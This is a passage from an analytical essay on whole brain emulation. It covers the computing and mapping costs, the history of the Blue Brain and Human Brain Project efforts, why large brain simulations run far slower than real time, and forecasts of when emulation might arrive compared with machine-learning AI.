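The emulation would use 30 megawatts, as much power as 1.5 million brains at 20 watts each. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $21 million a year, a small part of the total.

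One of the largest new AI sites has enough power for about thirty such emulations and costs far more than $1 billion, the top of Sandberg's range of budgets. The richest buyers can therefore already afford the hardware, but Moravec's question still applies to them. The essay puts a senior knowledge worker at about $200 an hour, so an emulation doing the same work at the same speed would cost 200 times as much. An owner would pay that for a scientific first but is unlikely to pay it for ordinary work.

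### What a brain-like learner would cost

A brain-like learner needs no scan, so its builders avoid a cost that might reach $100 billion, but they have to pay for the computing it uses while it learns. If it needed the same 20,000 GPUs, eighteen years of experience at real-time speed would cost about $6.3 billion at today's rental price. Each failed learning rule would add to the total, and sixteen full eighteen-year runs would cost about as much as Schons's first human map.

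A sensible project would start with mouse-sized networks rather than a whole human childhood. Schons estimates that a mouse-sized network of simple neurons needs about 20 GPUs, which cost $350,000 a year to rent. For the price of simulating one human childhood, researchers could run 18,000 mouse-years of experiments and discard the rules that fail. They could also stop a human-sized run after a year or two if it learned nothing. But a rule might work well in a mouse-sized network and never produce language in a larger one, and researchers could discover this only through an expensive run.

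Once a run succeeds, nobody has to pay for it again. Moravec pointed out that animals have to learn individually, whereas a robot's learning can be copied to other machines. A large computer can do the training once and pass on the result. A scanned brain could be copied in the same way, but each additional donor would need a new scan.

### What Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project bought

Two European projects have spent large sums on brain simulation. The Swiss university EPFL and IBM started Blue Brain in May 2005, under the neuroscientist Henry Markram. According to Bostrom's postscript from that year, they planned to build an accurate copy of a neocortical column, a small cylinder of cortex, within two to three years. The copy would run in real time and have 10,000 neurons with realistic shapes and ion channels, joined by 10 to 100 million synapses. Their later goal was to simulate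 the whole brain. In a 2009 talk, Markram said a human brain could be built in ten years.

The Swiss government eventually gave Blue Brain about 20 million francs a year. In 2015 the team published its best-known result, a model of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with 31,000 neurons and some 37 million synapses. It reproduced several patterns of activity that biologists had measured in real tissue. A later model had more than 4 million neurons. The project ended in December 2024 without having modelled a whole mouse brain, and former members founded the Open Brain Institute to keep the project's models and software in use.

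The Blue Brain team filled a virtual block of tissue with neuron shapes taken from laboratory samples and used statistical rules, rather than a scanned connectome, to decide where the neurons' branches connected. Critics objected that the simulated tissue performed no task, so nobody could tell whether it worked as a piece of cortex should.

Markram's next project, the Human Brain Project, was much bigger. In 2013 the European Commission chose it as one of two flagship research programmes, each of which was to receive about €1 billion over ten years. Its best-known aim was to simulate the whole human brain. In July 2014, after the leaders dropped much of the research on cognition from the core plan, neuroscientists including Zachary Mainen and Alexandre Pouget organised an open letter that called the project too narrow and badly run. Hundreds of colleagues signed it and threatened a boycott.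 The theorist Peter Dayan considered a large-scale simulation of the human brain radically premature. A mediation committee agreed with much of the criticism in 2015, and the project replaced its leadership and shifted its focus towards shared tools.

The Human Brain Project had received €607 million by the time it ended in September 2023, including €406 million from the European Union. It paid for work on the neuromorphic machines in Manchester and Heidelberg. It also produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, a research platform called EBRAINS, and personalised brain models that doctors have tested for planning epilepsy surgery, but it did not produce a simulated human brain.

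These projects show the risks of trusting promised dates and of giving a whole field's money to one leader's plan. They are weaker evidence about whether copying works, since neither had a synapse-level map of a mammal's brain to copy. Markram's teams built large models first and estimated the missing data. Most researchers now want to collect the data first, starting with small animals, partly because spending on simulation did so little to fill the gaps in the data.

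### Who pays now

Public agencies pay for much of the mapping. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched a programme in 2023 to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build what a complete mouse map would need by 2033. For the human brain, the NIH aims only to map single cells and where they send their axons, according to the Science Museum's *The most complete map of a brain is unveiled today*. In Britain, UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes publicly funded work meant to lead to a map of the mouse brain.

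This support is not secure. The NIH programme belongs to the BRAIN Initiative, whose budget Congress cut from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025. The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026) quotes a former grant holder who called a one-month deadline for a new round of funding "crazy". Neuroscience also lacks permanent facilities for work on this scale. The Simons Foundation (2021) contrasted the field with physics, which has national laboratories where scientists share very expensive equipment. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that a human map would need a facility the size of a chip factory, with thousands of microscopes.

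Companies and charities cover part of the rest. Google Research contributes software and computing. Google compares its work on a small part of the mouse brain to the early Human Genome Project, when scientists spent years on a fraction of the genome while they improved their methods. E11 Bio is a focused research organisation, a nonprofit with a full-time team working on a single technical problem. Eon Systems, which made the virtual fly, is a private company.

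The most prominent new project in 2026 will record brain activity rather than map wiring. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary Stevens and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are funding an AI model of the human brain, for a sum that Stanford will not disclose. Scientists plan to record about 14,000 hours of brain activity from roughly 100 people over five years. According to the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026), volunteers in the first experiments will watch and describe natural scenes while scanners record their brain activity from outside the skull, using two methods. One of these, functional MRI, averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time. The finished model may predict brain activity well, but it will simulate the brain rather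 than emulate it.

The 2026 essay guesses that emulation itself receives only low tens of millions of dollars a year. At $30 million a year, a $100 billion map would take more than 3,000 years to pay for. The International Space Station cost roughly $150 billion, so a group of governments could afford the map if they wanted it enough. AI companies could afford it too, since the industry is spending hundreds of billions of dollars. But unlike a data centre, which can earn money as soon as it opens, a brain map earns nothing until somebody has a working model. The essay calls investment on that scale unlikely before human-level AI arrives by another route.

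Schons proposes to raise the money in stages. About $100 million would pay for a convincing emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly or a young fish. If that worked, about $1 billion would pay for the first mouse emulation, and tens of billions for the first human one. He warns that the mouse and human figures could easily be ten times too low. The human figure also depends on further savings, because it is below his own estimate of $100 billion for a map at current equipment prices. A single rich donor could pay for the first stage, and funders would then have far better evidence about whether to pay for a mouse.

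## From the first working system to real-time speed

A working copy of a brain could still think far more slowly than a person. Researchers have already run networks with as many neurons as a human brain, but every such run with a published speed was at least 65 times slower than real time. If the first intelligent system ran that slowly, its builders might wait years before it could keep up with a person. The length of the wait depends on what makes the runs slow and on whether fast hardware is the last requirement to be met.

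### The record of large runs

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Machine | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | Almost 1,000 trillion | Spiking neurons with several firing patterns | 27 processors | 4.3 million |
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 100 trillion | Highly abstract spiking neurons | Sequoia, 96 racks | 1,542 |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Point neurons | K computer | 2,400 |
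| K computer, 2019 | 6.04 billion | 24.5 trillion | Point neurons | K computer, 63,504 nodes | 322 |
| Fudan Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Leaky integrate-and-fire | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments per neuron | Fugaku | 32 |
| CerebroSim, September 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Leaky integrate-and-fire | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Not published |

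Eugene Izhikevich's computers took 50 days to simulate one second of brain activity, according to his website, as quoted in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*. The K computer in Kobe took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity in a network about 1% the size of the brain's, as *K computer is unleashed for largest neuronal network simulation ever* reports. Markus Diesmann, a neuroscientist on that project, predicted that exascale computers, which perform 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, could simulate a whole brain cell by cell. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated a whole brain this way on a cluster about an eighth as fast.

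The mouse cortex run has far fewer neurons but much more detail in each. The model has 86 connected brain regions, according to Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, which supplied the biological data. It ran 32 times slower than real time, which is good for this kind of work. Anton Arkhipov, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that such detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026) gives a more typical example, a detailed model of one region of rat cortex that takes about six days on 120 processors to simulate ten minutes of activity, roughly 860 times slower than real time.

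*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent run but not its slowdown. The computing took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds, but the paper does not state how much brain time that covered. The slowdown would be about 2,900-fold if the run covered one second of brain time and about 50-fold if it covered a minute.

The published figures are only roughly comparable. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024) used time steps of 1 millisecond. The K computer runs used steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so they needed ten times as many to simulate the same period. The Digital Brain's slowdown also increased with its neurons' firing rate, from a factor of 65 at 7 times a second to 79 at 15 and 119 at 30.

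### Why none of these networks is intelligent

Nobody has mapped a whole human connectome, so the builders of human-sized networks had to invent the wiring. For the Digital Brain, Lu and colleagues scanned a team member's brain with magnetic resonance imaging, which divided it into cubes 3 millimetres wide. They gave each cube neurons in proportion to its grey matter. Another type of scan, which tracks water moving along bundles of axons, gave the probability that a neuron in one cube connects to a neuron in another. A program then drew the individual connections at random according to these probabilities.

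A cube of cortex in this model contains about 830,000 neurons. The scan doesn't show which of them connect to each other, or even which way an axon carries signals. The model therefore has the large-scale layout of a particular person's brain but none of that person's memories or skills.

Earlier runs had even less of a brain's structure. Dice Insights' *Supercomputer Launches World's Largest Neuronal Network Simulation* (2013) notes that the neurons in the 2013 K computer run were randomly connected, because the aim was to test the machine. IBM took its long-range wiring from a map of the macaque brain, according to Popular Science's *Simulated Brain Ramps Up To Include 100 Trillion Synapses* (2012), but used a model for the local wiring.

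A randomly wired network starts without an adult's knowledge but might still become intelligent by learning, as a brain-like learner is supposed to. The Digital Brain, CerebroSim, the mouse cortex and Izhikevich's human-sized network could not learn because they had no plasticity. Feng and colleagues left it out because biologists don't know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain.

The Digital Brain comes closest to performing a task. A volunteer in a scanner rated how pleasant 30 pictures were. Lu and colleagues inferred from the scans the signal that reached the volunteer's visual cortex, fed it into the model and let it spread. They then used a formula fitted to the volunteer's real brain activity to predict the ratings from the simulated activity, and the predicted and actual ratings had a correlation of 0.575. This suggests that the model's large-scale wiring carries signals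 to roughly the right places. But the model never processed a picture, and the fitted formula produced the predicted ratings.

The model's size also had little effect on these results. Lu and colleagues fitted a version with only 200 million neurons to the scans, and found that larger versions produced almost the same scan signals. A good match with brain scans is therefore no evidence that the other 85.8 billion neurons did anything useful.

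These runs show that computers can handle a network of the right size, and how fast they can run it. They don't count against the copying argument, because none of them was an attempt to copy a brain synapse by synapse.

### Random wiring is easier to store

CerebroSim can also save memory by regenerating each neuron's list of synapses instead of storing it, which a real copy could not do. When a neuron fires, the program puts the neuron's number and a few other values into a random-number generator, which produces the list. The same starting values always give the same list, so the program can discard it after each spike. In a test on 144 nodes, this method and a more compact index reduced memory use to 21.8% of what it had been.

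The method works because a short set of rules generated the wiring. Those of a particular adult brain can't be generated this way, so an emulation has to store every synapse. A brain-like learner could start with wiring generated from rules, but the program would have to store the new strength of each synapse that experience changed.

LineShine has enough memory to store a connectome. At 16 bytes per synapse, 100 trillion synapses take 1.6 petabytes, and the nodes that Feng and colleagues used have about 10.6 petabytes. But only 1.2 petabytes of that is fast memory, so some synapses would have to go into slower memory, and the run would take longer.

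The software is also not ready to simulate a real brain's wiring. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) expect their program to handle networks with about as many neurons and synapses as the human cortex on JUPITER, a new European supercomputer. They leave two improvements to future work: loading a complete connectome efficiently from a file, and letting synapses appear and disappear during a run on many GPUs.

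### Why the runs are slow

Arithmetic is not the main obstacle. With the allowances used earlier for point neurons, up to 40 operations per neuron per millisecond and ten per synapse update, one second of the Digital Brain at 7 spikes per second needs about

$$8.6 \times 10^{10} \times 40 \times 1{,}000 \;+\; 4.78 \times 10^{13} \times 7 \times 10 \approx 7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{operations}$$

The Fudan cluster can in theory perform 1.26 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, so it should have run almost 20 times faster than real time, but it ran 65 times slower than real time. CerebroSim likewise used about 1% of the theoretical speed of its nodes, and the mouse cortex run used under 2% of Fugaku's.

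The simulation spends its time moving data. In each step, the program updates every neuron's voltage and sends a list of the neurons that fired to the processors that hold their targets. Those processors add each spike to the input of each target neuron before the next step begins. In the Digital Brain, each step simulates one millisecond of brain activity and takes 65 milliseconds to run.

Sending the lists is slow because the messages are tiny. In CerebroSim, an average message contains 357 bytes and has to reach about 19,000 of the program's 295,000 processes. A network link reaches full speed only with packets of roughly 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, so messages this small could use as little as 4.4% of its capacity. Feng and colleagues therefore bundle messages that are going the same way and pass them through intermediate processors. Because their model includes the brain's delays, a spike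 takes an average of 76 steps to reach its target, so the program can also send urgent spikes first and the others when the network is free. These changes made the whole program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as a version with standard communication software.

Delivering the spikes is slow because the target neurons are scattered through memory, even if the program stores all of one neuron's outgoing synapses together. For each synapse, the processor has to fetch a number, make a small addition and write it back. Two parts of the program may also try to change the same neuron at once. Programmers usually prevent this with locks, which make one part wait for the other. Feng and colleagues avoid locks by letting only one part of the program update each neuron.

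Lower firing rates would not speed up the Digital Brain much. Raising the rate from 7 to 30 spikes per second more than quadruples the number of spikes but less than doubles the slowdown. Extending a straight line through those two points to zero spikes gives a slowdown factor of about 49, so most of the running time goes to work that the program does whether or not neurons fire.

### Why more processors help less and less

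A simple formula for the time a run takes on *P* processors is

$$T(P) = \frac{W}{P} + C$$

where *W* is the work that the processors can share and *C* is the time they spend waiting for messages. Doubling the number of processors halves the first term but not the second, which may even grow.

Feng and colleagues measured this effect. For the whole brain, four times as many nodes gave 3.8 times the speed, which is close to ideal. They also simulated half a brain, which gave each node less to do. Going from 2,304 to 9,216 nodes made that run 3.7 times faster, but doubling the nodes to 18,432 made it only another 1.5 times faster. A whole brain on a machine twice as large would give each node as much work as in that last test, so a similar loss is likely.

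Extra processors are much easier to use for a larger network than for a faster one. RIKEN's *Fugaku Showcase* (2026) describes MONET, a simulator that has run 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses on Fugaku. When its developers enlarge the network and the machine together, the computing time hardly changes. This kind of scaling allows larger simulated brains but doesn't speed up the simulation of a given brain.

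Wiring affects speed, so records set with simple wiring are a poor guide to the speed of a real copy. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin Brain*, compared their scan-based network with an artificial one in which each cube connected only to two neighbours. The artificial network ran much faster because each GPU had to send spikes to at most two others. The paper also lists a billion-neuron model of the cerebellum, a part of the brain with very regular wiring, that ran in real time in 2019.

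### The argument for a slow first success

The argument that the first human-level copy would be slow assumes that researchers have everything they need except the hardware. They would then start as soon as a computer could run the copy at all, even if it ran slower than real time. That computer would be the largest they could afford, so they could not buy a faster one. The copy would also be slow because its code would be new and its model would include many details that later turned out to be unnecessary.

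Bostrom suggested that researchers can learn to replace groups of neurons with simpler programs only after a whole brain is running. If so, the first team could not avoid some of the waste. In Bostrom's estimates, the simpler programs reduce the computing power needed by a factor of 1,000, equivalent to 15 years of progress if hardware doubles in speed every 18 months.

The first working copy can't be too slow, because somebody has to notice that it works. Suppose the team needs an hour of brain time to see whether the copy can hold a conversation. That hour would take 2.7 days at the Digital Brain's slowdown of 65, 64 days at IBM's 1,542, a year at about 9,000, and almost 500 years at Izhikevich's 4.3 million. A team would probably not attempt it at a slowdown much above 9,000.

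### How long the wait would be

If speed doubles every *D* years, a system that starts with slowdown *S* reaches real time after

$$t = D \log_2 S$$

A system that runs 65 times slower than real time has to double its speed about six times, because log<sub>2</sub> 65 is about 6. At 18 months per doubling, that takes about nine years. Eliminating a slowdown of 119 takes about ten years, 1,542 about 16, and 9,000 about 20.

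The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Eighteen months was the usual figure for processors when Bostrom wrote in 1998, but brain simulations depend more on memory and links, which have improved more slowly. The table shows the results for a slowdown of 65 at several rates, including the hardware growth rates given earlier.

| Rate of progress | Time to double | Wait from a slowdown of 65 |
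|---|---|---|
| Simulations of a square millimetre of cortex, 2014 to 2023 | About 9 months | 4 to 5 years |
| Peak arithmetic speed | 15 months | 8 years |
| Bostrom's figure for processors | 18 months | 9 years |
| From IBM's run to the Digital Brain, 2012 to 2024 | 2.6 years | 16 years |
| Speed of reading memory | 2.9 years | 18 years |
| Capacity of links between chips | 4.1 years | 25 years |

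The fastest rate comes from a network small enough to run on a modest cluster, where links between machines matter less, and it includes gains from better code and specialised chips. The rate from IBM's run to the Digital Brain is more relevant to a whole brain, but even that may be too fast, because the Digital Brain has half as many synapses as IBM's run. Nine years is therefore optimistic if builders rely on better hardware alone.

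A more detailed copy would start further from real-time speed. The human brain has about 9,500 times as many neurons as the mouse cortex model. If computing time grew in proportion, a human brain at that level of detail would run about 300,000 times slower than real time on Fugaku, even if it fitted in memory. Reaching real time would then take 27 years if computing speed doubled every 18 months. This is a crude estimate, because most of the human brain's neurons are small cerebellar cells that need fewer compartments.

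### Spending, better code and faster chips

Builders do not have to rely on hardware alone. If a larger machine makes the copy *m* times faster and better code makes it *c* times faster, the wait falls to

$$t = D \log_2 \frac{S}{m\,c}$$

If a larger machine made the simulation four times faster and better code made it another eight times faster, the slowdown would fall from a factor of 65 to about 2, and the wait for real-time speed would fall from nine years to a year and a half.

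More spending could make the simulation much faster, because the Digital Brain did not run on an especially powerful machine. Each of its 14,012 GPUs reads about 1 terabyte a second from memory. xAI's Colossus has 100,000 GPUs that each read 3.35 terabytes a second, or about 24 times as much in total. If memory speed were the only limit, the Digital Brain would run on Colossus about 2.7 times slower than real time. The actual slowdown would be greater, because more GPUs also have more messages to exchange. Still, an AI company could probably close much of the gap to real-time speed immediately with the budget it has.

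The argument for a slow start assumes that the first team has already spent all it can. But Bostrom expected funding to rise sharply once human-level AI existed, so a slow success might quickly attract the owner of a much larger machine. Electricity would also limit the machine's size. Dharmendra Modha, who worked on IBM's 2012 run, calculated that a computer fast enough to run it in real time would need 12 gigawatts, which he compared with the brain's 20 watts. Twelve of the largest new AI sites together use about that much. Chips have become more efficient since 2012, but the example shows why nobody would close a 1,500-fold gap in speed by buying more of the same machine.

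Better software made brain simulations on the K computer more than seven times faster between 2013 and 2019. In 2013 the machine ran 1.73 billion neurons 2,400 times slower than real time. By 2019 it ran 3.5 times as many neurons 322 times slower than real time. Part of the improvement came from wiring that depended on distance, so fewer spikes had to travel far. At 18 months per doubling, hardware would take about four years to provide a sevenfold speedup.

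Once a copy works, researchers can also test the shortcuts that Bostrom had in mind. At 65 times slower than real time, an hour-long test would at first take almost three days, but each successful shortcut would make the next test faster.

The analog neurons on Heidelberg's accelerated BrainScaleS-2 chip run about 1,000 times faster than biological ones. In The Transmitter's *How neuromorphic computing could improve AI* (2026), the researcher Mihai Petrovici explains how neuromorphic computing can speed up brain simulations and reduce their energy use.

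But each of these chips has only 512 neurons, so a human brain would need about 170 million of them. The links between chips would be an even greater problem. If the machine runs 1,000 times faster than the brain, a spike that takes a millisecond to cross the brain has to cross the machine in a microsecond. On LineShine, a message takes slightly longer than that to make a single hop between nodes. Accelerated chips are therefore much better suited to small networks than to a whole brain. Builders of a brain-like learner could still use them to put a small network through 20 years of experience in about a week and see whether its learning rule remains stable.

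### What slowness costs an adult and a learner

An emulated adult would have its abilities from the start, so it could do some work at any speed. At a slowdown of 65, an eight-hour working day would take about three weeks. The emulation couldn't hold a normal conversation or control a robot, but it could work on a proof or write an essay in a virtual world that ran equally slowly. At the $40,000 an hour given earlier for renting 20,000 GPUs, each hour of its thought would cost $2.6 million. It would be useful mainly as proof that the method works, which might attract the money for a faster machine.

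A brain-like learner can do almost nothing until it has learned. If it needs 20 years of experience, a slowdown of 65 means

$$20 \times 65 = 1{,}300\ \text{years}$$

Even if the brain simulation ran in real time, its builders would wait 20 years to find out whether it worked. To finish within a year, they would need to run it 20 times faster than real time, a speed researchers have reached only for a tiny patch of cortex.

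The builders would not really wait 1,300 years, because they could move the learner to a faster machine whenever one became available. If speed keeps doubling every *D* years, the experience it has gained after *T* years is

$$E(T) = \frac{D}{S \ln 2}\left(2^{T/D} - 1\right)$$

With *S* = 65 and *D* = 1.5, the system reaches 20 years of experience after about 14 years. It gains only two years of experience in the first nine, while it is slower than real time, and eighteen in the next five. If speed doubles only every 2.9 years, as memory read speed does, reaching 20 years of experience takes about 24 years. Both results assume that machines keep getting faster well beyond real time, although processors would then have even less time to exchange messages.

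Starting early would therefore gain very little. A team that waited nine years would miss only two years of the learner's experience, and would have nine more years to improve its learning rule. A first learner is also unlikely to succeed on slow hardware, because nobody would know that it had succeeded until it had grown up. To try enough learning rules to find a good one, researchers would need machines that could run a childhood quickly. The argument for a slow first success applies mainly to emulation.

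### When hardware is already plentiful

Even for emulation, the argument fails if hardware does not arrive last. Robin Hanson pointed out that emulation needs three technologies: scanning, models of brain cells, and cheap enough computers. If computers come last, the first emulations are slow and expensive, and everybody can watch them improve. If cell models come last, the change could be sudden, because the computers and scans would already be available. In 2010 Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg made a similar argument about AI software in general. The longer hardware improves before the software is ready, the more copies people can run at once, or the faster they can run them.

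Suppose computers become able to run an emulation in real time 15 years before anybody has a working map and model. At 18 months per doubling, the same money then buys

$$2^{15/1.5} = 2^{10} \approx 1{,}000$$

times as much computing as one real-time emulation needs. The owners could run 1,000 copies in real time or, if their machines allowed it, one copy 1,000 times faster. With a doubling time of 2.9 years, the factor is only about 36.

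Extra hardware would probably be used more to run additional copies than to speed each one up. Separate copies don't have to exchange spikes, so a thousand of them need only a thousand times as many processors. To make one copy a thousand times faster, engineers would have to overcome the communication delays that limit today's simulations. The first emulations might therefore be numerous even if each one thought no faster than a person. Bostrom expected more from speed, and wrote that an upload on a fast computer would be a weak form of superintelligence, with human abilities but much faster thought.

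Hardware currently looks likely to be ready before the connectome and cell models needed for a copy with point neurons or a few compartments per neuron. The largest machines of 2026 have enough memory for such a copy, but a human connectome would cost far more than the computer, and nobody knows how to turn it into accurate cell models. If those models need hundreds of compartments per neuron, or much of the cell's chemistry, computers could become the limit again, and the first copies would run slowly.

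## When this route could succeed and what could arrive before it

Forecasters have been predicting dates for this route for almost thirty years, and enough of those dates have passed to check the predictions. The hardware arrived about when they expected, but the neuroscience it requires did not.

### Bostrom's forecast from 1998

Bostrom gave separate dates for the hardware and the neuroscience. For the hardware, he started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second, and assumed speeds would keep doubling every 12 to 18 months. On that trend, the best machines would reach his low estimate for the brain, 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, between 2004 and 2008, and his high estimate, 10<sup>17</sup>, between 2015 and 2024.

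Both forecasts were right. IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed the low figure by October 2005, and the American supercomputer Summit passed the high one in 2018. From the 1997 machine to El Capitan in 2024, the number of doublings was

$$\log_2 \frac{1.74 \times 10^{18}}{1.5 \times 10^{12}} \approx 20$$

Twenty doublings in 27 years is one every 16 months, which is within Bostrom's range, although he trusted the trend to continue for only about fifteen years. He also expected AI researchers to wait up to a decade longer for machines this fast. But by 2024 they were ahead, since xAI's Colossus is faster than El Capitan, at least at the low precision that AI training uses.

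Bostrom guessed that the necessary neuroscience would be available by 2012. He reasoned that computational neuroscience had hardly existed in 1982, and that better electrodes, scanners and computers were on the way. The instruments did improve, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the rate at which neuroscientists can record data from neurons has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. But nobody has yet worked out the brain's learning rules, so progress in instruments seems a poor guide to when a discovery will follow.

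Bostrom's paper made a case for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033, though in a 2008 postscript he put the probability below 50%. The date may still turn out to be right, and if it does, the reason will probably be backpropagation, which he had expected to scale badly.

### Dates by level of detail

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom extended the trend in supercomputer speed to estimate when a supercomputer could emulate a brain at each level of detail. They got 2019 for a spiking network, 2033 for electrophysiology, 2044 for the metabolome, 2063 for the distribution of protein complexes and 2111 for single molecules. No supercomputer reached the 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s needed for a spiking network until 2022. To reach the 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s needed for electrophysiology by 2033, the speed record would have to double every eight or nine months from 2024, about twice as fast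 as it has since 1997.

Sandberg's 2014 model adds the other requirements and dates an emulation by whichever arrives last:

$$T = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\ T_{\text{scanning}},\ T_{\text{neuroscience}})$$

The hardware date comes from the random scenarios described earlier, in which the level of detail is usually electrophysiology or a neighbouring level and the growth of computing power eventually levels off. In the program, large-scale research on scanning begins at a random time in the 30 years after 2014 and succeeds about ten years later, give or take ten. The neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a running model starts at the same time, but Sandberg gave it a wider spread of 30 years because nobody can say in advance how hard an open scientific problem will be.

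Sandberg ran the model on two histories of computing power, one from Koh and Magee and the other from the economist William Nordhaus.

| | Koh and Magee's data | Nordhaus's data |
|---|---|---|
| Median date, if emulation ever arrives | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of the dates | 2053 to 2080 | 2047 to 2074 |
| Chance before 2040, if it ever arrives | 2.4% | 10% |
| Hardware comes last | 56% | 32% |
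| Neuroscience comes last | 35% | 51% |
| Scanning comes last | 8% | 17% |
| Computers never become powerful enough | 20% | 51% |

The median dates leave out the scenarios in the bottom row. With those included, the first dataset gives a 40% chance of emulation by 2064, and the second gives about 25% by 2059.

The level of detail matters most for the hardware date. At El Capitan's price, the model's median budget of $32 million buys about 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. If prices halve every two years, the same budget will buy the 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s needed for the five-compartment brain described earlier in about 2029, and the 10<sup>22</sup> needed for the electrophysiology level in about 2057. If five compartments are enough, the date depends almost entirely on scanning and neuroscience, and Sandberg's figures for both are guesses. He says readers should take the predictions "with a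 great deal of salt". Because the model has no budget for scanning, it probably understates how often scanning would be the last requirement met.

### Current forecasts

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish within three to eight years. A May 2026 Allen Institute article gives the same range and says a human emulation is probably a few decades away. *Future projections for mammalian whole-brain simulations based on technological trends* (Igarashi, 2025) extends current trends in supercomputers, connectomics, cell classification and recording.

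| Brain | Schons, for a convincing emulation | Igarashi, for a simulation at the level of cells |
|---|---|---|
| Fly or young zebrafish | 2029 to 2034 | No date |
| Mouse | 2030s, or ten years later | About 2034 |
| Marmoset | No date | About 2044 |
| Human | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Probably after 2044 |

The two sets of dates look similar, but Igarashi's standard is lower. A simulation can include every cell without behaving like the animal, as the human-sized runs have shown. Igarashi also relies on trends in instruments, and Bostrom misjudged neuroscience by relying on such trends.

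Schons calls his date for human brain emulation optimistic. He assumes that small-animal emulation works first and that somebody then spends tens of billions of dollars. His error bars extend to the end of the century. The fly will be the first check on this schedule. If nobody has an accurate fly emulation by the mid-2030s, the mouse and human dates will have to move back too.

### Whether machine learning gets there first

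Most forecasts for human-level AI by any route are earlier than these. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews them for RAND, an American research organisation. Prediction markets and models based on computing trends have central estimates in the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI within one to four years. In the latest large survey of AI researchers that the review covers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, down from 2060 in a survey one year earlier.

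These forecasts are not very reliable. Sarma and colleagues note that framing the question differently can move the answers by 10 to 15 years, and the same researchers who said 2047 put the full automation of labour in 2116. But AI has advanced very quickly since that 2023 survey, so its dates are more likely to be too late than too early. Even 2047 is about as early as Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. The philosopher Saad (2025) describes progress towards detailed human emulations as modest compared with progress in deep learning.

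*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that an emulation could not compete with AI even if it arrived soon afterwards. The 20,000 GPUs needed for one emulated person could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 GPUs each. Researchers might be able to reduce the number of GPUs needed by training a smaller network to imitate the emulation. According to the essay, this might work for a few seconds of behaviour, but the imitation would probably not stay faithful over months. Meanwhile, AI developers would be making their own systems more efficient.

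Neuromorphic AI is more likely than emulation to arrive early, because it needs the brain's learning method but no scan. It also attracts more money. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company that wants to build brain-inspired models that use much less power than today's. According to Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*, which quotes Wired, Flourish hopes neuroscientists and AI researchers can find a single core algorithm in the brain and use it in systems that never stop learning. If emulation receives about $30 million a year, $500 million would fund it for almost 17 years. The investment is still tiny compared with spending on mainstream AI, so to reach human level first, Flourish would have to find something important that a far larger industry has missed.

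### If machine learning stalls

The order could change if deep learning reached a limit that more data and computing did not remove. AI companies might then turn to the brain for whatever their systems lacked.

The emulation essay considers a 20% chance per decade that neuroscience supplies such a missing idea and saves five years, an average saving of one year per decade, which it calls generous. Its central estimate of neuroscience's contribution to AI progress is only 3%, based mainly on the historical record. Of the 20 major deep learning innovations it lists, only the neural network itself (1958) and the convolutional network (1989) drew heavily on neuroscience. However, these innovations come from decades in which engineers kept finding improvements without looking at the brain, so they are weaker evidence of what would happen if engineers ran out of ideas.

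Governments might also stop machine learning deliberately. According to the essay, emulation could matter mainly if a worldwide moratorium on advanced AI gave researchers time to finish it. On Schons's optimistic schedule, the moratorium would have to last more than twenty years. It would presumably also ban brain-like learners, which are AI by any ordinary definition, so only emulation would benefit.

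Without a moratorium, a stall would probably help neuromorphic AI more than emulation, because a company could use one good idea about how the brain learns as soon as somebody found it. An emulation would still need a complete map of the brain and accurate models of all its cell types.

### How far AI can speed up brain mapping

AI could also bring emulation itself forward. Jain and Lichtman (2026), who both work on connectomics, argue that AI will drive much of the field's further progress, including predictive models of neural circuits. Tracing the neurons could become very cheap. The emulation essay estimates that images of a human brain would contain about 10<sup>21</sup> voxels (three-dimensional pixels), and that an efficient program needs about 1,000 operations for each:

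$$10^{21} \times 10^3 = 10^{24}\ \text{operations}$$

One H100 would take about 33 years to do this, so renting enough of them would cost less than $1 million.

Laboratory work is much harder to speed up. If AI makes the digital part of a project *a* times faster, the total time is

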